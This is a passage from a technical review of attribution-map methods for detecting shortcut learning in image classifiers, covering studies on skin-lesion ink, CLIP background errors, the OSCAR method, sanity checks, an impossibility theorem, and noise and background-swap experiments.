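For most diagnoses, $\tau$ was −0.889, which means that accuracy was lower at the higher limit in about 94% of the pairs, assuming no ties. For melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, $\tau$ was +0.806, so accuracy was higher at the higher limit in about 90% of the pairs. Both P-values were below 0.0001. The results are consistent with the model treating ink as a sign of melanoma or seborrheic keratosis. That would make it right more often, though for the wrong reason, when the patient had one of these conditions, and wrong more often when the patient had something else.

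These figures measure how consistent the trend was, not how large. $\tau$ would be the same whether accuracy fell steadily from 60% to 59% or from 60% to 30%. Each subset also contains all the photographs in the smaller ones, so neighbouring accuracies tend to be similar, and an ordinary P-value overstates the certainty. The figures also don't prove that ink caused the errors. A model's attribution might fall more on ink when the lesion itself is unclear, and the model would make more mistakes on those photographs even if the ink had no effect.

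The models behind these figures had also trained on about 8,000 additional photographs. The preliminary test mentioned earlier used the original dataset and combined all diagnoses. For two of its four combinations of attribution method and region statistic, accuracy did not trend downward as attribution on ink increased, perhaps because opposite trends for different diagnoses partly cancelled out.

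The researchers then replaced everything in the pictures except the ink with the image's average colour, which removed the lesion, and ran the models again. The model trained on the original data kept its prediction for 52% of the photographs. The model trained on the balanced data switched to "Other" for 79%, so it can have kept its prediction for at most 21%. Pfau and colleagues prefer this behaviour because "Other" can serve as a refusal to diagnose. The difference suggests that balancing reduced the model's dependence on ink, which the comparison of variances could not establish. However, a model might give nearly all such unusual pictures the same diagnosis, in which case its prediction would be unchanged wherever it had given that diagnosis before, whatever the ink looked like.

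In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues started with the errors of CLIP and asked which ones came from the background. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of every class and choosing the best match.

To make an attribution map, they divide the picture into patches and group those that CLIP represents in similar ways. They then prevent CLIP from using one group at a time and record how much the match with the class name falls. If $\Delta s_k$ is the fall for group $k$, the importance of that group is

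$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

For example, if the match falls by 0.06 without the grass, 0.03 without the animal and 0.01 without the sky, the importances of these regions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When CLIP chooses the wrong class, the researchers make a map for that class, measure its IoU with masks of the foreground and background, and call the error foreground-driven or background-driven accordingly.

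They first applied this to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set. The hard set is meant to test whether CLIP depends on familiar backgrounds. They also built a benchmark, COVAR, by editing 1,650 ImageNet photographs. It shows each object in 20 settings, with further versions that change the object's size, the viewpoint and other features, for a total of 396,000 pictures. The table gives results for one version of CLIP, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

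| Pictures | Accuracy | Share of errors that are background-driven | Background-driven errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CounterAnimals, easy | 67.9% | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| CounterAnimals, hard | 53.4% | 7.3% | 3.4 |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 |
| COVAR, new viewpoints | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4 |
| COVAR, smaller objects | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4 |

CLIP's accuracy was 14.5 points lower on the hard set of CounterAnimals than on the easy one, but background-driven errors accounted for only about 1.4 of those points. Most errors in both sets were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The lower accuracy on the hard set is therefore weak evidence that CLIP depends on backgrounds. The COVAR results also show that accuracy alone does not measure reliance on backgrounds. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy to nearly the same level as shrinking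 the object, but the share of background-driven errors was twice as high for the smaller objects. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant beside a railway track, but called it a freight car when it was smaller.

However, this method of sorting errors may underestimate the role of the background, because IoU depends on how much of a region the map covers. Suppose an object fills 20% of a picture and the map highlights 15% of the picture, with 5% on the object and 10% on the background. Two thirds of the highlighted area is background, but its IoU is 5/30, or 0.17, with the object and 10/85, or 0.12, with the background. If the higher IoU decides, the error would count as foreground-driven, whereas it would count as background-driven by attribution share.

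Other parts of the procedure also depend on automatic tools. GPT-4o, a language model, classified which errors were confusions between similar classes, using only the names of the two classes and not the pictures. Image generators produced the new backgrounds and the surroundings for the smaller objects, and CLIP may make some mistakes because these pictures look unnatural.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared eighteen CLIP-type models on COVAR. For smaller objects, the share of background-driven errors ranged from 28.4% to 50.7%. They conclude that models that divide the picture into smaller patches depend less on backgrounds. The clearest support comes from two models trained on the same data, where the share was 30.5% with 16-pixel patches and 50.7% with 32-pixel patches. But patch size also sets the resolution of the attribution map. The map can't separate a small object from background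 in the same patch, which may account for some of the difference. Two of OpenAI's original models, tested on new backgrounds, differed slightly in the opposite direction, with 14.0% for the larger patches and 15.6% for the smaller ones.

### Comparing a model with reference models

High attribution on a region may reflect the task rather than a shortcut. Networks that identify hair colour and networks that identify gender both need to use the head region, so an overlap between their maps doesn't show that the hair colour network uses gender as a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with OSCAR, a method that compares the tested model with two others. One predicts the suspected attribute, such as gender, and so shows which regions contain clues to it. The other performs the same task as the tested model but is trained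 on data balanced so that the attribute is of little use.

The researchers tried this on celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. For the portraits, the tested model had to classify people as blond or not blond. Its 10,000 training pictures contained 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. It could therefore classify 99.5% of the training pictures correctly from gender alone. For the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with the same imbalance between men and women. The brain scans came from the Alzheimer's database that Böhle and colleagues used, and the suspected shortcut was again the patient's sex.

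OSCAR doesn't need named segments. It divides each picture into blocks, or each brain into the regions of an atlas, and ranks them by mean attribution. The median rank of each block across all the test pictures gives a rank profile for the model. If two models rank the blocks in a similar order, their profiles have a high correlation. Let $r_{tg}$ be the correlation between the tested model and the attribute model, $r_{tb}$ the correlation between the tested and balanced models, and $r_{gb}$ the correlation between the attribute and balanced models. The main statistic is the partial correlation, which measures the similarity between the tested and attribute models that the balanced model doesn't explain:

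$$r_{tg \cdot b} = \frac{r_{tg} - r_{tb}\,r_{gb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{gb}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation can be 0 even when the tested and attribute models have a suspiciously high correlation, such as 0.81. This happens if each has a correlation of 0.9 with the balanced model, because the numerator is then 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. In that case, the tested and attribute models are no more similar than one would expect when all three networks respond to faces.

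The partial correlations were high for the models trained on the most unbalanced data. With ResNet50, a standard network, they were 0.96 for the portraits, 0.91 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. With a second network, they were 0.85 for the portraits and 0.79 for the X-rays. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits. The ordinary correlation between the tested and attribute models hardly changed for the X-rays, so a comparison without the balanced model would not have shown this change.

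A common alternative is to check whether a model's internal features contain information about the attribute. Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the features of the portrait models. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.982 for the most biased model and 0.972 for the balanced one, so both models contained nearly all the information needed to identify gender, even though one was much less accurate for groups that were rare in its training data. The partial correlation distinguished between the two models much better.

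The partial correlation still doesn't measure how much the shortcut matters. It was higher for the brain scans than for the second network's X-rays, even though the brain scans had a smaller loss of accuracy in the worst-affected group. One reason is that a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the differences. If the tested and balanced models have a correlation of 0.99, only about 2% of the variation in the tested model's profile remains unexplained. A partial correlation of 0.9 would then describe a pattern within that 2%, which might have little effect on the predictions.

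The significance tests also need caution. Dividing a portrait into 16-pixel blocks gives 196 ranks, but ResNet50's Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells before enlargement, so many neighbouring blocks have nearly the same values. The researchers note that this similarity affects their P-values. The correlations were stable when they retrained the models with different random seeds.

OSCAR also has stricter requirements than a table of named segments. Someone has to suspect a particular attribute, label it in the data and train two additional models. The images must be aligned so that each block covers roughly the same part of the face or body in every image. A watermark that moved between corners would be spread over several blocks, as in the average maps discussed earlier. If the balanced model also uses the attribute to some extent, part of the shortcut gets subtracted along with the task. For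 the brain scans, the researchers didn't have enough patients to balance the data completely.

Achara and colleagues then tested whether the regions they had found affected the predictions. They made a map of the blocks that contributed most to the partial correlation and subtracted a similar map of the blocks that the tested and balanced models had in common. They used the resulting map to adjust the strength of features from different parts of the picture just before the final classification, without retraining the model. For ResNet50 on the portraits, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shifted the map's values to the wrong places, that accuracy averaged 21.1%, so the gain depended on adjusting the right regions.

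They chose the strength of the adjustment using three quarters of the test pictures, which requires labelled examples from every group, and measured the result on the rest. Accuracy improved much less on the X-rays. In the worst-affected group, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for the second network. The researchers suggest this is because fluid around the lungs doesn't always appear in the same place, so a single map for all patients can't separate the regions that show the disease from those that reveal the patient's sex.

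## Whether the attribution maps reflect the model

An average over many pictures can be precise and still wrong. Suppose an object's attribution share varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average over 1,600 pictures is then 0.2/√1600, or 0.005. But suppose the attribution method also favours sharp edges or the middle of the frame, which adds 0.1 to the object's share in every picture. With a bias of $b$, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and $n$ pictures, the typical error of the average is

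$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With four images, the random error is already no larger than the bias. With 1,600, the random error is negligible, but the bias keeps the total error at 0.1. If an unbiased method would have given 0.40, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51 and excludes that value.

The bootstrap can't reveal this bias, because every resample contains it. Comparing two models cancels the bias if the method is equally biased for both. But in the figures given earlier, two attribution methods put MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B2 in opposite orders, which suggests that an analyst can't assume the bias is equal.

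How well a region statistic describes a model depends on the faithfulness of the attribution maps, meaning how well they reflect what determines the model's output. Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly for an ordinary network, so they test attribution methods in cases where they know at least part of what determines the output.

### Randomising the model

If an attribution map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on several networks, including Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. They randomized the weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the pixels, and compared the maps before and after. Their main measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order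 and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Randomising the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. In a second test, the researchers trained networks to memorise shuffled labels, so accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still gave positive attribution to most of a handwritten digit.

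For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. The correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient term by the pixel's value, so part of the image remains in the map whatever the network's weights are. In the extreme case of a white digit on a black background coded as 0, every background pixel scores exactly 0, and the digit's share of the absolute attribution is 1 whether the network is trained or random.

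Taking absolute values before averaging has the drawback of keeping the part of the map that depends least on the model. An analyst who does this with either method needs a randomised network for comparison.

Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence in a method's favour, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomising its own network and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model uses, but this result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

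A method can also fail the randomisation test partly because of the pictures used. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used pictures with two objects and trained networks to name one or the other. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. An auditor should therefore run the test on pictures like those in the audit.

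### Planted objects with a known role

A stronger test gives the same object different roles in two networks. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, both on this full set of pictures.

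Before any attribution method was tested, the networks were checked to see which parts of the images they used. Without the pasted objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes replaced by grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%.

Attribution on the object should therefore be higher for the object network than for the scene network. Yang and Kim rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, computed the mean attribution on the object, and averaged it over the correctly classified pictures. Their model contrast score is this average for the object network minus the average for the scene network. An auditor would do the same calculation, but here the correct answer is known. They use a difference because a method that gave every pixel zero would otherwise seem excellent at ignoring irrelevant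 objects.

A second measure, which requires only the scene network, is the percentage of pictures in which the object receives less attribution than the scenery it covers would have received. Yang and Kim treat the other pictures as false positives. They found that some methods produced more false positives than others, and that the ranking of methods changed with the measure.

"False positive" may be too harsh a term for maps of absolute values. The scene network did slightly better without the objects, so in some pictures the object probably made the network less likely to choose the correct scene. A faithful map of absolute values should show that influence.

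Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, the first with a dog in every picture of one scene class, the second with a dog in every picture of two classes, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies the class when it appears only in bamboo forests, but is uninformative when it appears in every class. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points in the networks trained with it in one to six classes, and changed accuracy by at most two points in the rest. Yang and Kim conclude that the dog's importance generally declines as it becomes more common, and expect its attribution to decline too. But the effect of removing the dog looks more like a sudden step than a steady decline, so a method that gave the dog the same attribution in the first six networks could well be right.

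These tests suit region statistics because they use the same masks and averages. However, the researchers knew what they had planted, so the results can't show whether someone would notice a cue that nobody suspected.

### Grids with disconnected pictures

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) made it impossible for some image regions to affect the output. They arranged four photographs in a square, passed each one through the convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own classifier at the end. The score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution on them is wrong. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

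Methods that follow the gradient back to the pixels did almost perfectly, because the gradient on a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Grad-CAM gave attribution to both photographs of the class, because it averages each feature's gradient over the whole grid and applies that average everywhere as the feature's weight. If a feature responds equally to two dogs but only one of them affects the score, both dogs get the same attribution, and the share on the relevant dog is 0.5 instead of 1.

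How much this matters depends on the network. A ResNet averages its last grid of features before classifying, so the gradient for a feature is the same in every cell and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. VGG16, the network in Hinns and Martens' tables, has layers after the grid that can weight the same feature differently in different places, so Grad-CAM can mark a feature in a place where it has no effect on the network's output.

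The team also ran the methods on ordinary grids, where all four photographs can affect the score. At the pixel level, positive attribution from gradient methods was nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from having less of the network to explain.

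Blurring the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients also helped greatly. On VGG11, with a wide enough blur, they located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did. Summing signed scores over a large segment should have a similar effect, because it also cancels fine noise. But blurring did not improve the maps from gradient times input on ResNet18, or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, a step that re-centres the values passed between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that re-centring makes the signs of the contributions arbitrary. If so, signed sums of gradient times input mean little in the many networks that use batch normalisation.

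### What a cell in a late layer contains

Apart from being coarse, Grad-CAM maps have the problem that the features in a cell come from a much larger area than the cell covers. In a convolutional network, the width of that area, called the receptive field, is

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{m<l} s_m$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_m$ is the step by which layer $m$ moves its filter. For the last convolutional layer of VGG16, this gives 196 pixels. Each cell in that layer's 14-by-14 grid marks a square 16 pixels wide, but its value can depend on a square 196 pixels wide, in an image only 224 pixels wide. That is about 150 times as many pixels.

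Pixels near the centre usually have more influence because they reach the cell by more routes. With two successive filters three pixels wide, the central pixel of a row has three routes and the outermost pixel has one. The marked cell is therefore a reasonable guess at the location, but training can produce a feature that depends on pixels further out. If a cell on a horse's body responds to a watermark 80 pixels away, the cell's attribution counts towards the body, and even a perfect mask can't correct this.

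In a transformer with global attention, every patch can receive information from every other patch in the first layer. Nishankar and colleagues use this to explain Grad-CAM's poor result on EfficientViT-B2, where its share on the main object was only 0.27. They found that the strength of the model's final features varied less across the image than in Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows (a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56, over 20 images). Global attention can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 also has it and Grad-CAM's share there was 0.56.

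### Tests on vision transformers

Much of the evidence about attribution methods comes from convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues used the pointing game to rank ten methods on each of eight networks. The average correlation between the networks' rankings was 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. A method that does well on ResNet-50 may therefore do badly on a transformer.

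The correlation may understate how well the rankings transfer, because their version of the pointing game barely separates good methods. A hit meant that the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object, and a random pixel did so 61% of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM scored 1.00, but only 60% of its attribution fell inside the object's outline.

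A map can also locate the object without being faithful, since the network may use the background. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured faithfulness correlation. For each picture, they changed a random set of pixels, recorded the change in the output, and repeated this 20 times. If the map is faithful, changing sets with more attribution should change the output more.

The results were close to useless. Average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and no method did consistently better than the others across the networks (P = 0.57). The correlations typically had a standard deviation of 0.23 between pictures. Chance alone would produce the same spread, since the correlation between two unrelated sets of 20 numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. Each set of changed pixels also contained only 224, less than half a percent of the image, so the changes probably had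 little effect on the output. As the researchers say, the test failed with these settings, and the results don't show that all the maps are equally unfaithful.

Removing larger pieces gives clearer results. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divides each picture into 196 patches and blanks them one at a time, starting either with the most important according to the map or with the least important. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves:

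$$\text{faithfulness} = AUC_{\text{least first}} - AUC_{\text{most first}}$$

A random order would score about 0, because removing patches from either end would do about the same damage. On ImageNet, all four methods scored well above that: 0.27 for attention rollout (which combines the attention weights of all the layers), 0.34 for LRP, 0.37 for AGCAM and 0.38 for BiCAM, the paper's own method. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM came from identifying unimportant patches. When the program removed the most important patches first, AGCAM's order did slightly more damage (an area of 0.161 against 0.165), and those patches matter most to someone looking for shortcuts.

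However, beating a random map is only weak evidence that a map reflects a particular model. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) compared several kinds of map on nine target tasks, and the random map came last on all four measures in every task, behind even maps made for a separate model. Two competent classifiers will often depend on the same object, so a map made for one can predict fairly well how removing parts of the image affects the other. A test of whether a map reflects one particular model should therefore include maps from another model.

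Stability does not show that a map is faithful to the model either, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. When Nishankar and colleagues slightly altered the picture, attention rollout on ViT-B/16 changed less than any other method, but its maps were nearly flat and its pointing score was 0.64, close to chance. Some methods also fail to produce usable maps. Grad-CAM++ gave none for 78 of 100 pictures on MaxViT-S, so an average over the other 22 would describe an unusual subset.

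### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what can be inferred from attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is defined as before, except that the baseline output can be an average over many images. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular Shapley method, have both properties.

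The theorem concerns a local question, such as whether the score changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. It makes two assumptions:

- The pixel can take values outside the small interval in question, and the baseline includes some of those values. A black baseline usually does, unless the pixel is itself nearly black.
- The possible models include ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with a function made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

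Now take any two behaviours inside the interval, such as "constant" and "rising", and any rule that chooses between them using only the attributions. Let specificity be the probability that the rule is right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity the probability that it is right when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

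Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

For example, if a model's score depends on a single pixel with brightness 0.8 and the baseline is black, completeness requires that pixel's attribution to equal the current score minus the score for a black pixel.

| Model | Score when black | Score at 0.8 | Score between 0.7 and 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
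| A | 0 | 5 | Constant | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | Rises from 3 to 7 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | Constant | 0 |

B and C have the same attribution, but only B responds to a small change in brightness. A and C behave identically near 0.8 but have different attributions. The general proof likewise fixes the function's behaviour inside the interval, then changes the function outside it to give the attribution any desired value. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, so summing attributions over a mask doesn't avoid the problem.

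Despite the theorem, attributions can still be meaningful for a different question. Model A's attribution of 5, for example, correctly gives how much blackening the pixel would lower the score. When a model adds up separate effects of its features, integrated gradients gives exactly the effect of setting each feature to its baseline value. That generally isn't true in networks where features interact.

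The theorem also considers the least favourable model, so it doesn't show that attributions fail for typical trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three small image datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. All the methods were close to guessing, including plain gradients, which are neither complete nor covered by the theorem. This is discouraging, but a single pixel usually has a tiny effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the total attribution over a whole watermark would be equally bad at predicting the effect of removing the watermark.

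The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 unit for each unit of change in a feature, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. For one feature, testing $n$ random values detects such an effect with a probability of at least $1 - 0.6^n$, or 92% with five tests. For ten pixels that can vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% takes about 20,000 tests. Altering a region as a whole, as most experiments on shortcuts do, takes far fewer tests because it doesn't try every combination of pixel changes.

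*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can't represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups can. However, the networks it proposes learn their groups during training and build their predictions from those groups. Adding up an ordinary network's attributions inside a mask drawn afterwards doesn't give the same guarantee.

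### Low overlap with an expert's mask

A classifier may correctly detect a disease even though its attribution map mostly misses the area a doctor has outlined. The model may be relying on something else in the image, the map may be wrong, or the model may need only part of the outlined area.

Chest X-rays show how hard it is to tell whether low overlap comes from the map or the classifier. Grad-CAM maps usually overlap with a radiologist's outline less than another radiologist's outline does, and the gap is especially large for small abnormalities. A coarse map would miss the outline of a small abnormality even if the classifier relied only on that abnormality. But small abnormalities are also harder to detect, so a classifier may be more likely to learn a shortcut. Radiologists also disagree about where some abnormalities end, so even a perfect map could not match all of their outlines.

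Comparing attribution methods on a single model helps show how much the results depend on the maps. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, applied several methods to one ResNet-50 network and measured the maps' IoU with the true outlines of objects. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, it was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for integrated gradients, 0.46 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP. Because the network was the same each time, the differences must come from the attribution methods and the thresholds. An auditor who had used only SHAP might have blamed the low IoU on the network attending to the background.

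A map that marks only the part of the object the classifier needs gets a lower IoU, so these figures don't show that Grad-CAM is the most faithful method. VarGrad had an IoU of 0.40 in the same comparison, but when Nishankar and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on other photographs, VarGrad's attribution share on the object was 0.58, the same as Grad-CAM's.

The IoU figures also need careful interpretation. Somani and Prasad report that Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60% of the object on PASCAL VOC, measured against outlines from a segmentation program. A map's IoU can't exceed the fraction of the object it covers, so an IoU of 0.70 must come from a different threshold or different masks.

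A further experiment can sometimes show whether attribution in an unexpected place is correct. In one of Rao and colleagues' ordinary grids of photographs, occlusion was used to explain the score for one kind of dog, but it also gave attribution to a different kind of dog in another photograph. When they disconnected the photographs, the attribution on the second dog disappeared. The second dog had therefore affected the score in the ordinary grid, and a benchmark based on expected locations would have penalised a correct map.

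### Controls for a region statistic

High overlap can mislead as well. Suppose an object fills the middle of a picture, with half its width and half its height, and a map is brightest at the centre and fades evenly to zero at the edges:

$$A(u,v) = (1-|u|)(1-|v|), \qquad -1 \le u,v \le 1$$

This map uses neither the model nor the content of the picture, but 56% of its attribution falls on the object. A uniform map would put 25% there, so the size-corrected score is (0.5625 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.42. Correcting for size removes the advantage of large segments but not of central ones.

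Any study that reports region statistics should therefore also compute them for control maps, using the same pictures and masks. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like for a watermark that covers 4% of the picture.

| Map | Share on the watermark |
|---|---:|
| Trained model | 0.12 |
| Uniform map | 0.04 |
| Centre-weighted map | 0.01 |
| Edge detector | 0.10 |
| Same network with random weights | 0.09 |

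The watermark receives three times the share of attribution that the uniform map gives it, but only slightly more than it gets from the edge detector and the random network, which both respond to its sharp lettering. The analyst should test the difference between the model and each control image by image, and use several random networks because one may be unusual. Subtracting a control's share from the model's gives only a rough correction, since the bias may change with training.

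Two more controls are worth the effort when possible. One combines each picture's mask with the attribution map of another picture. This keeps the method's biases, including any preference for the centre, but breaks the link between the map and the picture's content. The other is a network trained on the same task without the suspected cue, like the balanced models described earlier. It shows how much attribution the region receives from a competent model whose training didn't reward the shortcut, which a random network can't show.

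Researchers also often compare several attribution methods. Somani and Prasad found that Grad-CAM and LIME maps of the same photograph often had an IoU below 0.4. They recommend treating agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not as proof that the maps are correct, and consider a region more likely to be meaningful if different kinds of method highlight it. This is reasonable if the methods make different kinds of error, but many don't. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one common version of LRP gives exactly the same map as gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms. Integrated gradients with a black baseline coded as 0 also gives that map, because the gradient in such a network doesn't change along the path from black to the picture. Agreement among these three methods on such a network therefore adds no evidence.

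Attribution methods with different formulas can still share a bias towards edges or the centre of the frame. Agreement is more informative between methods that work differently, such as integrated gradients and occlusion, and when the control maps disagree with both. If the methods disagree with each other, the conclusion depends on the choice of method and shouldn't be reported as a fact about the model.

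## Comparing region statistics with experiments that alter the image

The most direct way to measure how much a classifier relies on a region is to alter the region and record how the output changes. Two studies have done this and also computed region statistics on the same networks. In one, the two methods identified different models as the most dependent on the background. The other study compared training datasets, and both methods identified the same ones as producing the most dependent models.

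### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10's masks to add random noise either to the object or to everything around it. They tested ResNets and transformers that others had already trained in various ways, training only a new final layer for each to recognise RIVAL10's ten classes. Every network classified over 90% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. They then tested seven strengths of noise, with ten random draws per picture at each strength.

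If noise on the object does more damage than noise on the background, the network presumably relies more on the object. But the difference in accuracy is hard to compare between networks, because a network that copes well with all noise has little accuracy to lose. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) therefore divides the difference by the largest value it could have had:

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{\text{acc}_{bg} - \text{acc}_{fg}}{2\min(m,\ 1-m)}$$

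Here $\text{acc}_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the background, $\text{acc}_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, and $m$ is the average of the two. If a network's accuracy is 0.8 with background noise and 0.6 with object noise, $m$ is 0.7 and the RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is 0.6 because that is the largest difference possible with an average of 0.7, when the accuracies are 1.0 and 0.4. The RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object.

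ResNets with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, had the lowest RFS, far below that of ordinary ResNets. As the noise got stronger, RFS rose in transformers but hardly changed in ResNets. Transformers that divide the image into 32-pixel patches had a lower RFS than those that use 16-pixel patches. The noise test uses no attribution maps, so this result supports Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion about patch size without depending on map resolution.

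Moayeri and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for the same networks and measured their IoU with the object. The average IoU was similar across models. Four other statistics, including the attribution share, didn't consistently separate the models either, although CLIP's transformers tended to score low. The adversarially trained ResNets had high overlap with the object despite their low RFS, so an auditor with only the maps would probably have considered them less dependent on backgrounds than most.

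Both kinds of result differed between classes. Ships and birds had a low RFS in several networks, and IoU varied much more between classes than between models. In the pictures with the least attribution on the object relative to the background, the researchers found that networks were responding to water and coasts for ships, and to twigs and branches for birds.

Object size could explain some of this agreement. If every pixel gets equally strong noise, a small object gets less total noise than its background, which would lower the RFS. Small objects also tend to have a lower IoU and attribution share. When the researchers repeated the test with equal total noise in both regions, the differences between classes shrank slightly but remained substantial, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

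### Swapped backgrounds in image retrieval

Kobs and Hotho studied networks that convert each picture into a list of 128 numbers, so that pictures of the same item get similar lists. They trained one network design on three datasets: Cars196 (car models), CUB200 (bird species) and Stanford Online Products (items for sale on eBay). For each dataset they used five loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. They tested how well each network retrieved pictures of the same item, then replaced the background of every test picture with one of a hundred stock images and tested again.

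They also trained a second set of networks on pictures with randomly replaced backgrounds, using a different hundred images. The table averages the size-corrected score and the relative drop in retrieval performance over the five loss functions. The drops come from the paper's performance figures, which give 12.5% to 16% for ordinary training on Cars196, although the text gives around 20%.

| Dataset | Training backgrounds | Size-corrected score | Loss after swapping backgrounds |
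|---|---|---:|---:|
| Online Products | Original | 0.10 | 84% |
| CUB200 | Original | 0.25 | 38% |
| Online Products | Replaced | 0.28 | 25% |
| CUB200 | Replaced | 0.32 | 17% |
| Cars196 | Original | 0.50 | 14% |
| Cars196 | Replaced | 0.54 | 0.4% |

Higher scores go with smaller losses across all six rows. The order of the datasets also makes sense. Sellers often photograph a product several times in the same place, so the background helps to identify it. Birds appear in their habitats, which give some evidence of the species, while the cars appear in many different places.

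However, the score doesn't predict how large the loss will be. Networks with scores of 0.32 and 0.50 lost similar amounts, but at 0.54 there was almost no loss. The score can also move in the wrong direction. Replacing the training backgrounds reduced the loss in all 15 combinations of dataset and loss function, and raised the score in 14. In the exception, on Cars196, the loss fell from 13.6% to 0.8% while the score fell from 0.52 to 0.50.

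The swap may also exaggerate how much the networks need the background. The whole test set shares only a hundred backgrounds, so many pictures of different products get the same one. A network that uses backgrounds then loses useful evidence and also gets false evidence that these products match. Networks trained on replaced backgrounds have an additional advantage because they have already seen objects pasted onto stock images.

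### Why the two studies differ

The choice of statistic explains part of the disagreement. Unlike the size-corrected score, IoU penalises a map for covering only part of the object. But Moayeri and colleagues also measured the attribution share and compared mean attribution inside and outside the object, and these statistics didn't reproduce the differences in RFS either.

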